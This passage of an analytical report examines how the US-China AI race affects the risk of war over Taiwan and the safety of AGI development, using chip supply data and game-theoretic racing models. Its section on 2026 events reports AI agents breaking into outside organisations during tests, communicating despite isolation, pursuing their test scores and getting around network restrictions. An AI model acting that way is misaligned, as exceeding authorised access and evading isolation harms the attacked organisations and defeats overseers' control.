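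Chinese companies also rent computing power from data centres abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia. According to a think tank estimate quoted in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, rented capacity could make up a quarter of China's total AI computing power by the end of 2026. The Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to restrict such rentals. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need a licence to supply these chips to any customer in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil.

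China still has a stake in the fabs. About a tenth of TSMC's revenue in 2024 came from Chinese customers, mostly for chips that US export controls don't cover. China's dependence on the most advanced chips may also be greater than official sales suggest. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington bars from export to China.

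There is some evidence that this stake restrains Beijing. The Taipei Times (2025) describes a report that found China unwilling to target TSMC or the wider electronics supply chain, even while using trade measures against other Taiwanese industries. But a government that avoids economic losses in a trade dispute might still accept them in a war over territory. China also refrained from invading Taiwan for almost four decades before TSMC existed, so it is hard to tell how much of the peace since then is due to chips.

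### The fabs as a target

As the shield weakens, China loses a reason not to attack, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick suggest that the AI race could also give it a reason to attack. American developers have more computing power than their Chinese rivals, but most of it comes from chips made in Taiwan. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead, they could try to cut off its supply of new chips from Taiwan.

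Powers-Riggs and Bresnick cite China's restrictions on exports of rare earth metals and magnets as evidence that Beijing might target American supply chains. These restrictions show that China is willing to retaliate for chip controls and that it can do so in a way that would hurt it much less than war, although they warn that this leverage may shrink over time.

An invented example combines the two effects. Suppose Chinese leaders value control of Taiwan at 50 units. They expect to lose 80 units in lives, money and trade in a war, and another 18 from losing access to Taiwanese chips. They would gain 50 and lose 98, so they don't attack. Export controls then reduce the loss from chips to 4, and the leaders decide that slowing American AI would be worth 10. They would now gain 60 and lose 84, so they still don't attack.

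The result changes if the other costs fall to 55, perhaps because an American president seems unwilling to fight. Without the AI race, an attack would still gain China 50 and cost it 73. With the race, an attack would gain it 60 and cost it 59, so China would attack. The AI race is therefore unlikely to cause a war over Taiwan by itself, but it could matter a great deal if Beijing were already close to attacking.

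The figure of 10 units is the most doubtful, because it depends on Chinese leaders believing that AI will soon decide the balance of power, and on how much losing the fabs would slow developers who already own millions of chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick consider it debatable whether Xi and other top leaders think AGI is imminent.

### Moving the fabs to the United States

Washington is trying to reduce its dependence on Taiwan by bringing TSMC to Arizona. The company's first fab there began mass production in late 2024 and made a $514 million profit in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026). TSMC has finished the building for a second fab, which should start mass production in the second half of 2027. Equipment should begin to arrive at a third in September 2027, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves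 past initial hurdles* (2026).

In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned American investment to $265 billion. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* reports that this could eventually pay for ten fabs and two packaging plants in Arizona, but the company has given no timeline for the latest additions. Trump was due to speak at the groundbreaking for the project's fifth phase on 4 December, according to The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026). TSMC is also considering a $22 billion plant in Texas (Mencinger, 2026, *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings*).

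This is faster progress than many people expected, but it won't end American dependence on Taiwan soon. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, says TSMC expects to have about 30% of its capacity for the most advanced chips in the United States by 2030. Most of the rest would presumably remain in Taiwan. In 2025 Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote that chips made in Arizona would still have to go to Taiwan for packaging until TSMC could package them in America. They thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030, and the 2026 schedules don't clearly contradict that.

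If the United States does become less dependent on Taiwan, it may also become less willing to fight for it. That could make an attack more likely, because China would have less reason to fear American intervention. But it could also make an attack less likely to lead to war between the two nuclear powers.

For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that China attacks and a 50% chance that the United States fights if it does. The chance of a US-China war is then 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%. If relocation cuts the chance of American intervention to 30%, a US-China war becomes more likely only if the chance of an attack rises above about 17%. If the chance of an attack rises to somewhere between 10% and 17%, Taiwan is in more danger even though a US-China war is less likely.

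Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, expects relocation to have the opposite effect. He fears TSMC's investment will give the United States a larger economic interest in protecting Taiwan and could drag it into a war. This seems plausible while the Arizona plants still need Taiwanese engineers, suppliers and packaging, but less so once they can operate alone. Goldstein thinks guarding fabs would be a bad reason to fight China. If many Americans agree with him, US dependence on Taiwan will deter Beijing less than it appears to.

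### Whether either side sees a window closing

Relocation could also put time pressure on China. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that an attack on Taiwan would damage American AI most before the new fabs are ready, so if China were determined to slow the United States, it would have a reason to act soon. This is a version of the commitment problem, since China can't count on having the same leverage later.

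But if China mainly wanted Taiwan itself, it would have a reason to wait. Each new fab in Arizona might make Americans less willing to defend the island, and the PLA would have more time to repair the damage from the purges. Whether the AI race gives China reason to attack sooner or later therefore depends on whether Beijing cares more about AI or Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick agree with most analysts that politics will matter more to China than AI, which makes waiting the more natural choice.

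Xi may begin another term at a party congress in late 2027, and Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028. Some AI executives expect AGI at around the same time. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the combination could be volatile, but the timing alone is not evidence that one event will affect another. The officials who expect 2028 to be more dangerous cite Taiwan's election.

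American leaders might also feel pressure to use their advantage while they have it, because export controls would lose their effect if China learned to make enough advanced chips at home. They could tighten the controls further, or make firmer promises to Taiwan that Beijing would regard as a provocation. No source describes American officials planning to risk a war over Taiwan for this reason.

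Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system, is a useful comparison. According to Liang's summary of the intelligence assessment, the agencies think Chinese officials probably fear that it will make Washington readier to use force in a crisis. Such a fear could be a motive for preventive war, but the agencies think it has probably led China to take an interest in arms control in space. Fear of an American technology doesn't have to lead to an attack if there is something to negotiate about.

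### Expected trade and the 1941 oil embargo

Whether export controls make war more likely is part of an older debate about trade and peace. Liberal theorists argue that trading partners avoid war because they would lose the trade. Realists reply that dependence on a rival is dangerous and can push a state to seize what it needs. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that each side is right under different conditions, depending mainly on whether a dependent state expects trade to continue.

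Suppose a state earns 10 units a year from trade and looks ten years ahead. If it expects trade to continue, a war that ended trade would cost it 100 units. If it expects its rival to impose an embargo next year, the same war would cost it only 10, even though its trade today is the same. In that case, it also expects to grow weaker as the embargo takes effect, so it may prefer to fight while it is still strong. By the same logic, a state with little trade today may stay peaceful if it expects trade to grow.

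On this theory, the direction of American chip policy matters more than current sales. China had some reason to expect more trade after the December 2025 decision to allow H200 exports, until the November 2026 rule gave it reason to expect less. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said no further restrictions on older chips are needed, but Chinese leaders have seen the policy change often enough to doubt such assurances.

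China can also respond by becoming less dependent on foreign chips. The proposal to stop Chinese companies from using foreign foundries would reduce what China loses from an embargo, and so reduce the pressure to go to war over one. Copeland's theory therefore suggests that the danger is greatest during the transition, when China expects to lose access to foreign chips but can't yet replace them. Even then, advanced chips are a small part of China's foreign trade, so they would dominate its calculations only if its leaders thought AI was decisive.

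Japan in 1941 is one of Copeland's main cases and the example most often cited as a warning about chip controls. Japan imported roughly 80% of its oil from the United States. Washington restricted exports in stages, then froze Japanese assets in July 1941 after Japan occupied southern Indochina. The freeze became in practice an oil embargo, which the British and Dutch joined. Japan had enough oil for perhaps two years. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to capture the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

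In both cases, the United States tightened controls step by step on something a rival considered vital, and the source lay within the rival's military reach. But the comparison fails in several important ways.

Japan could capture oil wells and use the oil, but China could probably not capture Taiwan's fabs and make them work, because they need Dutch machines, imported materials and the cooperation of their engineers. An attack could deny chips to the United States but would gain China few. A chip shortage is also less urgent than an oil shortage, because the chips China already owns will work for years, while an army uses up its fuel. Meanwhile, China can make weaker chips at home, rent computing power abroad where the rules still allow it, or smuggle chips in.

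In 1941, Japan was already fighting a large war in China, and the American embargo threatened to stop its army and navy. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China before it would restore trade. China today is at peace, and chip controls don't threaten to halt its economy. Unlike Japan, it can also retaliate without fighting, for example by restricting rare earth exports. Nuclear weapons make a war with the United States likely to be far more destructive than any war Japanese leaders had to consider.

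Japan had begun expanding before the embargo gave it a deadline and a reason to attack the United States. If the comparison holds at all, it suggests that export controls could affect when China acts on its claim to Taiwan, which predates the controls.

### The case that AI makes war no likelier

The strongest reason to doubt that AI has made war more likely is that Beijing sought unification long before the AI race. Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that AI has changed Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. The Communist Party treats unification as part of China's "great rejuvenation", and Xi has tied his legacy to it.

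Hsiao also points out that China seems to be preparing to build its AI industry without TSMC. If Xi wanted the island for its fabs, he would have little reason to stop Chinese companies from using them. This is good evidence against the idea that China would invade to seize chip production, but weaker evidence against the idea that it would attack to deny chips to the United States. Losing TSMC would do China little harm if it no longer needed the company's chips.

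AI could make war less likely if it has made Taiwan more important to Washington. A promise to defend the island is more believable if abandoning it would cripple an industry that the American economy and armed forces increasingly depend on. Beijing would then expect an attack to bring the United States into the war. Hsiao wants Washington to use this dependence to build a business case, at home and with Beijing, for keeping Taiwan stable.

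Trump's conduct is mixed evidence for this argument. His administration announced a record $11 billion arms sale to Taiwan in December 2025, but he has since used the next package as a bargaining tool. Taiwanese confidence in American military support has fallen since he took office, according to Yang. If Taiwanese doubt that the United States would fight, Chinese leaders may doubt it too, and the American stake in Taiwan deters them only if they think the United States will act on it.

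Export controls might also make war less likely by limiting the PLA's capabilities. The Institute for the Study of War's *China & Taiwan Update, September 1, 2026* (2026) notes that Washington limits chip exports partly because China could use the chips in advanced military equipment. Chinese forces are trying to use AI in autonomous weapons, planning and battlefield simulations, so fewer chips could make an invasion harder. The effect is probably small at present, because the PLA's known problems are its purges and its limited ability to land an army, and because the companies approved for H200-class chips included several that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military.

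The state of the AI race gives China another reason to be patient. Hsiao writes that Chinese models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 appear to have narrowed the American lead, which most people measure in months. A government that is catching up has less reason to risk a war than one that is falling behind permanently. This argument would no longer apply if the gap started to grow quickly.

### What is evidence and what is conjecture

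American dependence on Taiwan's fabs and the limits on China's access to the chips they make are both well documented, but how these facts would affect a decision about war is mostly conjecture. No public evidence shows a Chinese leader arguing that export controls have left China with less to lose by attacking, or that an attack would be worthwhile to slow American AI. Nor is there better evidence that American dependence deters China.

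Nobody has measured how the Arizona fabs affect American willingness to fight, and analysts disagree about whether they raise or lower it. The closing window is the most speculative link because it requires Chinese leaders to believe that AI will be decisive and to care more about that than about taking Taiwan on good terms. If China did act before the window closed, a blockade is easier to imagine than an invasion, since China has rehearsed a blockade and could lift it in exchange for concessions.

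The risk of war over Taiwan currently depends more on Taiwan's politics and the PLA's readiness than on AI. AI competition probably has a small effect, and it is unclear whether it raises or lowers the risk. The effect could become large if Chinese leaders came to believe that AGI was near, that it would be decisive, and that the United States could not build it without Taiwan.

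## How racing makes AGI less safe

A race to AGI could end in disaster without leading to war. Developers can make an AI system safer by testing it for longer, putting more staff and chips into safety research, or waiting until they understand why it behaves as it does. All of these slow them down, so a developer that fears losing to a rival has a reason to do less of them.

Caution also protects a developer less in a race. A developer that slows down can lose to a careless rival and still suffer any disaster the rival causes. Gan (2026) writes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that each company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds.

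### A model of careless winners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this reasoning into a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A strong team can therefore take some precautions and still win, but a weak team can win only by taking risks.

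The safety level the winner chose is the chance that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster. A team gets 1 unit of benefit if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

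Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that some officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival, just as some people in the Cold War said they would be "better dead than Red".

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, the maximum capability is 2, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with complete safety. If one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now has a 1% chance of disaster, which cancels the gain. Neither team benefits from cutting its safety, so both remain completely safe.

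With five teams, the same cut still raises a team's chance of winning by half a point. But each team now wins only a fifth of the time, so the extra risk of disaster offsets just 0.2 points of that gain. Every team therefore cuts its safety. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. The gain from a further cut shrinks until it equals the loss at a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

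### Why more information can raise the danger

Now suppose that each of the two teams knows its own capability but not its rival's. A weak team knows it will probably lose, so it gains little from precautions that would matter only if it won. In this example, each team's best level of safety is half its capability. The stronger team always wins, and its capability averages 1.33, so its safety averages 0.67 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to a third.

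If all capabilities are public, the leader also has to consider how close its rival is. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and its rival's is 1.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, it would score 0.7, and the rival could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.5. The rival would do so because, at an enmity of 1, it prefers almost any chance of success to losing. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety to 0.3, the gap between the two teams' capabilities. It then wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. Across all possible gaps, the chance of disaster averages 42%.

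The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give when the maximum capability is 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

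In this case, more teams, more enmity and more information each make a disaster more likely, although with five teams it makes little difference whether capabilities are private or public. These patterns don't always hold. If the maximum capability is only 0.5 and two teams have an enmity of 0.5, making private capabilities public lowers the risk from 78% to 67%. Extra teams can also lower the risk. If the maximum capability is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

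None of these figures is a forecast. Nobody knows how to measure enmity or the importance of capability in a real race, or even how many teams to count. The United States and China are two hostile states, but each has several competing companies. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. However, few of those projects could plausibly have reached AGI first.

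The result about information complicates Kreps's argument for openness. Two hostile states might learn from published test results that they are nearly level, which is when the leader takes the most risk in this model.

### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Luck matters less as a parameter called decisiveness rises. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 88% of the time at a decisiveness of 10.

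In the model, a more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to help a state win. In the main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only if decisiveness is above 6. Below that, public information mainly reassures states that are far apart in the race, so they compete less. This makes the warning about openness much narrower, since AI research probably involves a good deal of luck, although it may become more predictable as AGI gets closer.

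Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical races, including the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The United States built up its own stock rapidly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The example shows that a state can race to close a gap that doesn't exist, but it doesn't show that the United States became less careful with its technology.

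The Manhattan Project is a closer match. American scientists published important work on nuclear fission until about 1940, when a bomb began to look feasible and they started keeping their results secret. In 1945 they tested the bomb even though some of them still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations had shown that this was very unlikely, so the test is only weak evidence that they were reckless.

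In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous, and find that both states then take fewer precautions. A state that takes precautions lowers its own chance of winning, while its rival shares the benefit of the added safety.

The greatest danger may come from the state that is behind. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up, but a very hostile state that is close behind may use it anyway. China could be in this position if its developers are about half a year behind and its leaders come to see AGI as decisive. If so, keeping China slightly behind could be more dangerous than letting it catch up.

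The models described so far assume that there is a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI gets too far ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because each firm would rather slow down in its own interest. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose whether to race or pause.

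Fudenberg and Koh also differ on secrecy. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the earlier models, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't use information about a close rival to reward restraint or respond to cheating. Real states can do both. Openness is therefore more likely to help if it lets rivals check that both are holding back, and more likely to hurt if both are determined to win.

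### Less time, more secrecy and weaker rules

Racing can make AGI less safe even if no developer deliberately cuts corners. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Researchers therefore know less about how to control AI by the time it reaches each new level of capability.

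Gan models how much extra time could reduce the risk of catastrophe. In his model, three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe in that period. If a common rule limited how much computing power each company could use to make AI more capable, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4%. If the companies kept racing but had to use a quarter of their computing power for safety, instead of a twentieth, the chance would fall only from 75% to 54%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures illustrate how much extra time might help and are not estimates of the risk.

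Racing also makes safety tests less useful. A test may show that a company is about to build something it can't control, but this helps only if the company can then stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that competition makes stopping harder, which reduces the value of much safety research, including tests for dangerous capabilities and hidden goals. This weakens the case for relying on technical research to make a race safe.

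Even well-meaning developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may go ahead while the others wait. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. For example, suppose an AI system is unsafe and each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 19% with two developers and 65% with ten. A race makes this worse if it leads more developers to try to build AGI, or gives them an incentive to believe favourable test results.

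Racing also encourages secrecy, since a developer doesn't want rivals to copy its best ideas. Outsiders then find it harder to spot mistakes, and the public can't properly debate risks it doesn't know about. Gan finds that if every company published its discoveries immediately, they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule, because none could get ahead. He accepts that companies in practice publish later and less fully, and that publishing would also help foreign rivals. Publishing could also give dangerous methods to careless people, so secrecy is not always bad for safety.

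Cooperation on safety research would help whichever country reached AGI first. Rendall and colleagues think it might succeed even if broader agreements fail, but a race makes each side less willing to help the other. *The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, describes a possible bargain in which the leading state shares some of its discoveries and the trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

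Racing can also weaken political support for regulation. Rendall and colleagues report that critics of AI rules, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. OpenAI has used the race with China to argue against restrictions on training AI with copyrighted material. Copyright rules would do little to prevent a loss of control, so this example mainly shows that the argument is convenient for companies. But opponents of regulation could use the same argument against more important rules. Legislatures also need time to write good rules.

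### What happened in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, which many people consider a cautious company, in effect said that it could not be cautious in a close race. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more powerful. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is unusually direct evidence that racing weakens safety precautions.

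The events of the summer are evidence on the other side. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI thought it had isolated them from one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test would score them. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

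Both companies then slowed down. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another agent got around network restrictions in September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October because, in internal tests, it had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks.

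These pauses show that the companies could still stop despite competition. They also fit Fudenberg and Koh's finding that rivals hold back when they think the danger is high enough. But the August pauses lasted only weeks and came after agents had attacked outsiders. A company might also pause to avoid lawsuits or protect its reputation, and those motives would not stop a government running a secret project.

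The incidents are weak evidence that racing causes accidents. Rendall and colleagues cite the Hugging Face attack to show that AI systems sometimes knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward, which could happen without a race. To attribute the incidents to competition, we would need to know whether the companies had skipped precautions they would have taken without it.

The events are even weaker evidence about competition between states. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies whose closest rivals are also American. If China is half a year behind, a pause of a few weeks gives up little of the American lead, so we can't tell whether the two companies would have paused if a Chinese company had been level with them. The United States and China also didn't agree to slow down together.

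In September, Amodei called for AI companies to "pace the frontier" so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed later that month, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in his model, because each company would still gain as much from moving faster, although the audits could reduce the risk.

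### Whether a lead buys time for safety

If developers are careless because they fear losing, one with a large lead should be able to be more cautious. Aschenbrenner relies on this idea when he argues that the United States should race and then use part of its lead to work on safety. The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports part of his argument. In the example with public capabilities and an enmity of 1, a leader that is at least 1 unit ahead takes every precaution, because its rival can't win by taking risks.

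The argument is strongest if safety work is much more productive near the end of the race. Researchers could then study systems close to AGI and use AI to do much of the research. A few months of work at that stage might achieve more than years of caution now. A country that had given up its lead earlier could be level with a rival when it most needed to slow down.

The safety benefit of a lead depends on its length. Gan calibrates his model so that a twelve-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. On the same assumptions, a six-month pause at the start of the dangerous period would cut it to a little under 60%. This would be a large improvement, but catastrophe would still be more likely than not. If AI could greatly speed up safety research, the same six-month pause would reduce the risk further.

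The leader must also choose to use the time for safety. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to a report that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, never provided the computing power. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the American government would insist on safety either, since the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" but shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want.

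The United States can also lead China without any American company having a similar lead over its closest competitor. If three American companies are nearly level, none of them can use the country's six-month lead to slow down without risking its own position. Gan finds that when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule. The government would have to make all the leading companies slow down together, and supporters of racing often oppose that kind of regulation.

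The lead must also last until the leader needs it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. People generally put the companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only the highest level would keep out the best-resourced governments. China could also respond to an American sprint by speeding up its own development. Both countries would then reach AGI sooner, and neither would have gained time. China might even attack before the United States could use its lead.

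Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore a better case for having a lead than for racing to get one. The United States could also lengthen its lead without hurrying its own developers, by protecting its models from theft or by slowing China down. But its main tool for slowing China is restricting Chinese access to advanced chips, which may give Beijing less reason to leave Taiwan's chip factories alone.

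## What a war over Taiwan would do to AI development

A war over Taiwan would cut off most new AI chips, which would slow AI development but might not end the AI race. Developers would keep the chips they already own, and governments at war would have strong reasons to take over those chips and rush AI into use. Mobilization, or redirecting a country's industry to the war, could speed up parts of AI development and make the work less careful.

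### How chip production would stop

The fabs could shut down without taking a direct hit. Bloomberg Economics (2026) describes a scenario in which China begins an invasion with missile strikes and cyberattacks. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial sites, so even accurate missiles might damage the fabs. Cyberattacks could cut off their power and water, and engineers might refuse to work under siege. A blockade would stop imports of materials and exports of finished chips.

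How long production stopped would depend on the cause. After a blockade, the fabs could restart once ships brought in fuel and chemicals, but engineers would have to recalibrate the machines and throw away many half-finished chips. Each chip spends about three months in a fab. Destroyed fabs would take far longer to replace. According to IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain*, a new advanced fab can cost more than $20 billion and take three to five years to start production, even if the builders can find the staff and equipment.

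Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, the processors that do a computer's calculations. The share of AI chip capacity lost would probably be greater. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the processors in AI chips at around 90%, and suggests that only two or three plants could run the process used to make most of them.

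A replacement supply chain would need advanced packaging and fast memory as well as fabs to make advanced logic wafers. *AI Chip Components*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists all three as bottlenecks. These have been scarce since 2023. South Korean companies make most of the memory, and a war over Taiwan would disrupt their shipping.

TSMC's Arizona plants, Samsung's in Texas and Intel's would replace some of the lost supply. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that current projects should raise American chipmaking capacity by about half by 2030, but only to about a tenth of world output. Chips made in Arizona may still need to be packaged in Taiwan. A company that switched from TSMC to Samsung or Intel would also have to redesign its chips for a different manufacturing process.

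Governments could reduce the effect on AI by rationing the remaining chips. AI processors compete with phone and laptop chips for capacity at the most advanced fabs. Bloomberg Economics assumes that output falls in line with the chip supply in every industry that uses chips. If Washington gave AI developers first claim on the fabs that were still working, they would lose less than this assumption implies, while phone makers would lose more.

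### Installed chips and new supply

Losing 80% of new chips is much less severe than losing 80% of all chips, because developers would still have their existing stock. Suppose they have 100 units and would add 150 in a year of peace, for a total of 250. If war cut the new supply by 80%, they would add only 30 and finish with 130, which is about half of what they would have had but still more than they started with.

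Better software also lets developers do more with the same chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient during the year, effective computing power would be 250 × 3 = 750 in peace and 130 × 3 = 390 in war. War would therefore slow the growth of effective computing power but not stop it.

Current estimates are close to these invented numbers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing capacity in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, so the total may now be near 40 million. At that rate, a stock of 100 would become 260 after another year.

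Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had been halving the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, close to a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

The table applies these rates to three possible losses. The 62% is Taiwan's share of advanced logic capacity. The 75% is Bloomberg Economics' estimate of how far production of advanced electronics outside China would fall in a war, and the 90% is roughly TSMC's share of AI processors.

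| Loss of new supply | Chips after a year | Effective computing power after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | 780 |
| 62% | 161 | 482 |
| 75% | 140 | 420 |
| 90% | 116 | 348 |

Even with a 90% loss, effective computing power more than triples, mostly because of software improvements. The software gain is the weakest part of the calculation, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. A chip shortage would slow their work, as would losing staff to other war duties.

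In the same example, effective computing power grows 7.5-fold a year in peacetime, so developers would reach 390, the figure after a year of war, in about eight months. A year of war would therefore delay them by about four months. Three years of war would delay them by about a year if the supply stayed at 30 units a year, or by about 20 months if algorithms also only doubled in efficiency each year during the war.

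A very long shortage would be more serious because chips wear out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says AI hardware generally lasts for several years and chips from the past two years make up a large majority of the stock. At 2.5-fold annual growth, their share would be 84%. If every chip lasted five years, developers would lose only the older 16% in the first three years of a complete cut-off, then nearly all the rest in the next two. A war that prevented any recovery in chipmaking for about five years could therefore stop AI development, but a shorter shortage would mostly delay it.

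Counting chips also understates what developers would lose, because newer chips are better suited to running AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6 times. During a war, developers would have to rely mostly on older designs.

### Which side would lose more

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an invasion would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because the West relies on Taiwan's best chips while export controls already keep most of them from China. Bloomberg Economics' war scenario supports this. China stops exporting its own chips, which limits Chinese industry's chip shortfall to 30%, while output of advanced electronics elsewhere falls by 75%.

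Vision of Humanity instead stresses that losing Taiwan's chips would hurt China too, because China is strong in simpler chips but behind in advanced manufacturing. The United States, the European Union, South Korea and Japan have already started to build their own plants and might recover better. The two views are compatible, since the United States could lose more new chips than China in the first year and still find it easier to rebuild.

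The United States also has far more chips to fall back on. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%, including China's own chips. One large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Suppose that when war begins, the United States has 72 units and China has 10. In a year of peace, the United States would gain 108 and China 15. War cuts the American gain by 80%, to about 22. The share of new chips that China makes itself is uncertain. If it is half, and China loses all of its imports and 30% of its own production, it would gain about 5. After a year the United States would have 94 units and China 15, so the American advantage would fall only from about 7:1 to about 6:1.

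If both countries continued at those rates for five years, the advantage would still be about five to one. But if Chinese output doubled every year while American supply stayed flat, the two would be almost level after five years. A war could also cut Chinese companies off from the computing power they rent abroad.

The United States would therefore keep its lead in a short war but might lose it in a long one. The prospect of losing it could itself be dangerous, because if American leaders thought AGI was within reach, they would have a reason to build it with the chips they already had, before China caught up.

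### Power, finance and data centres

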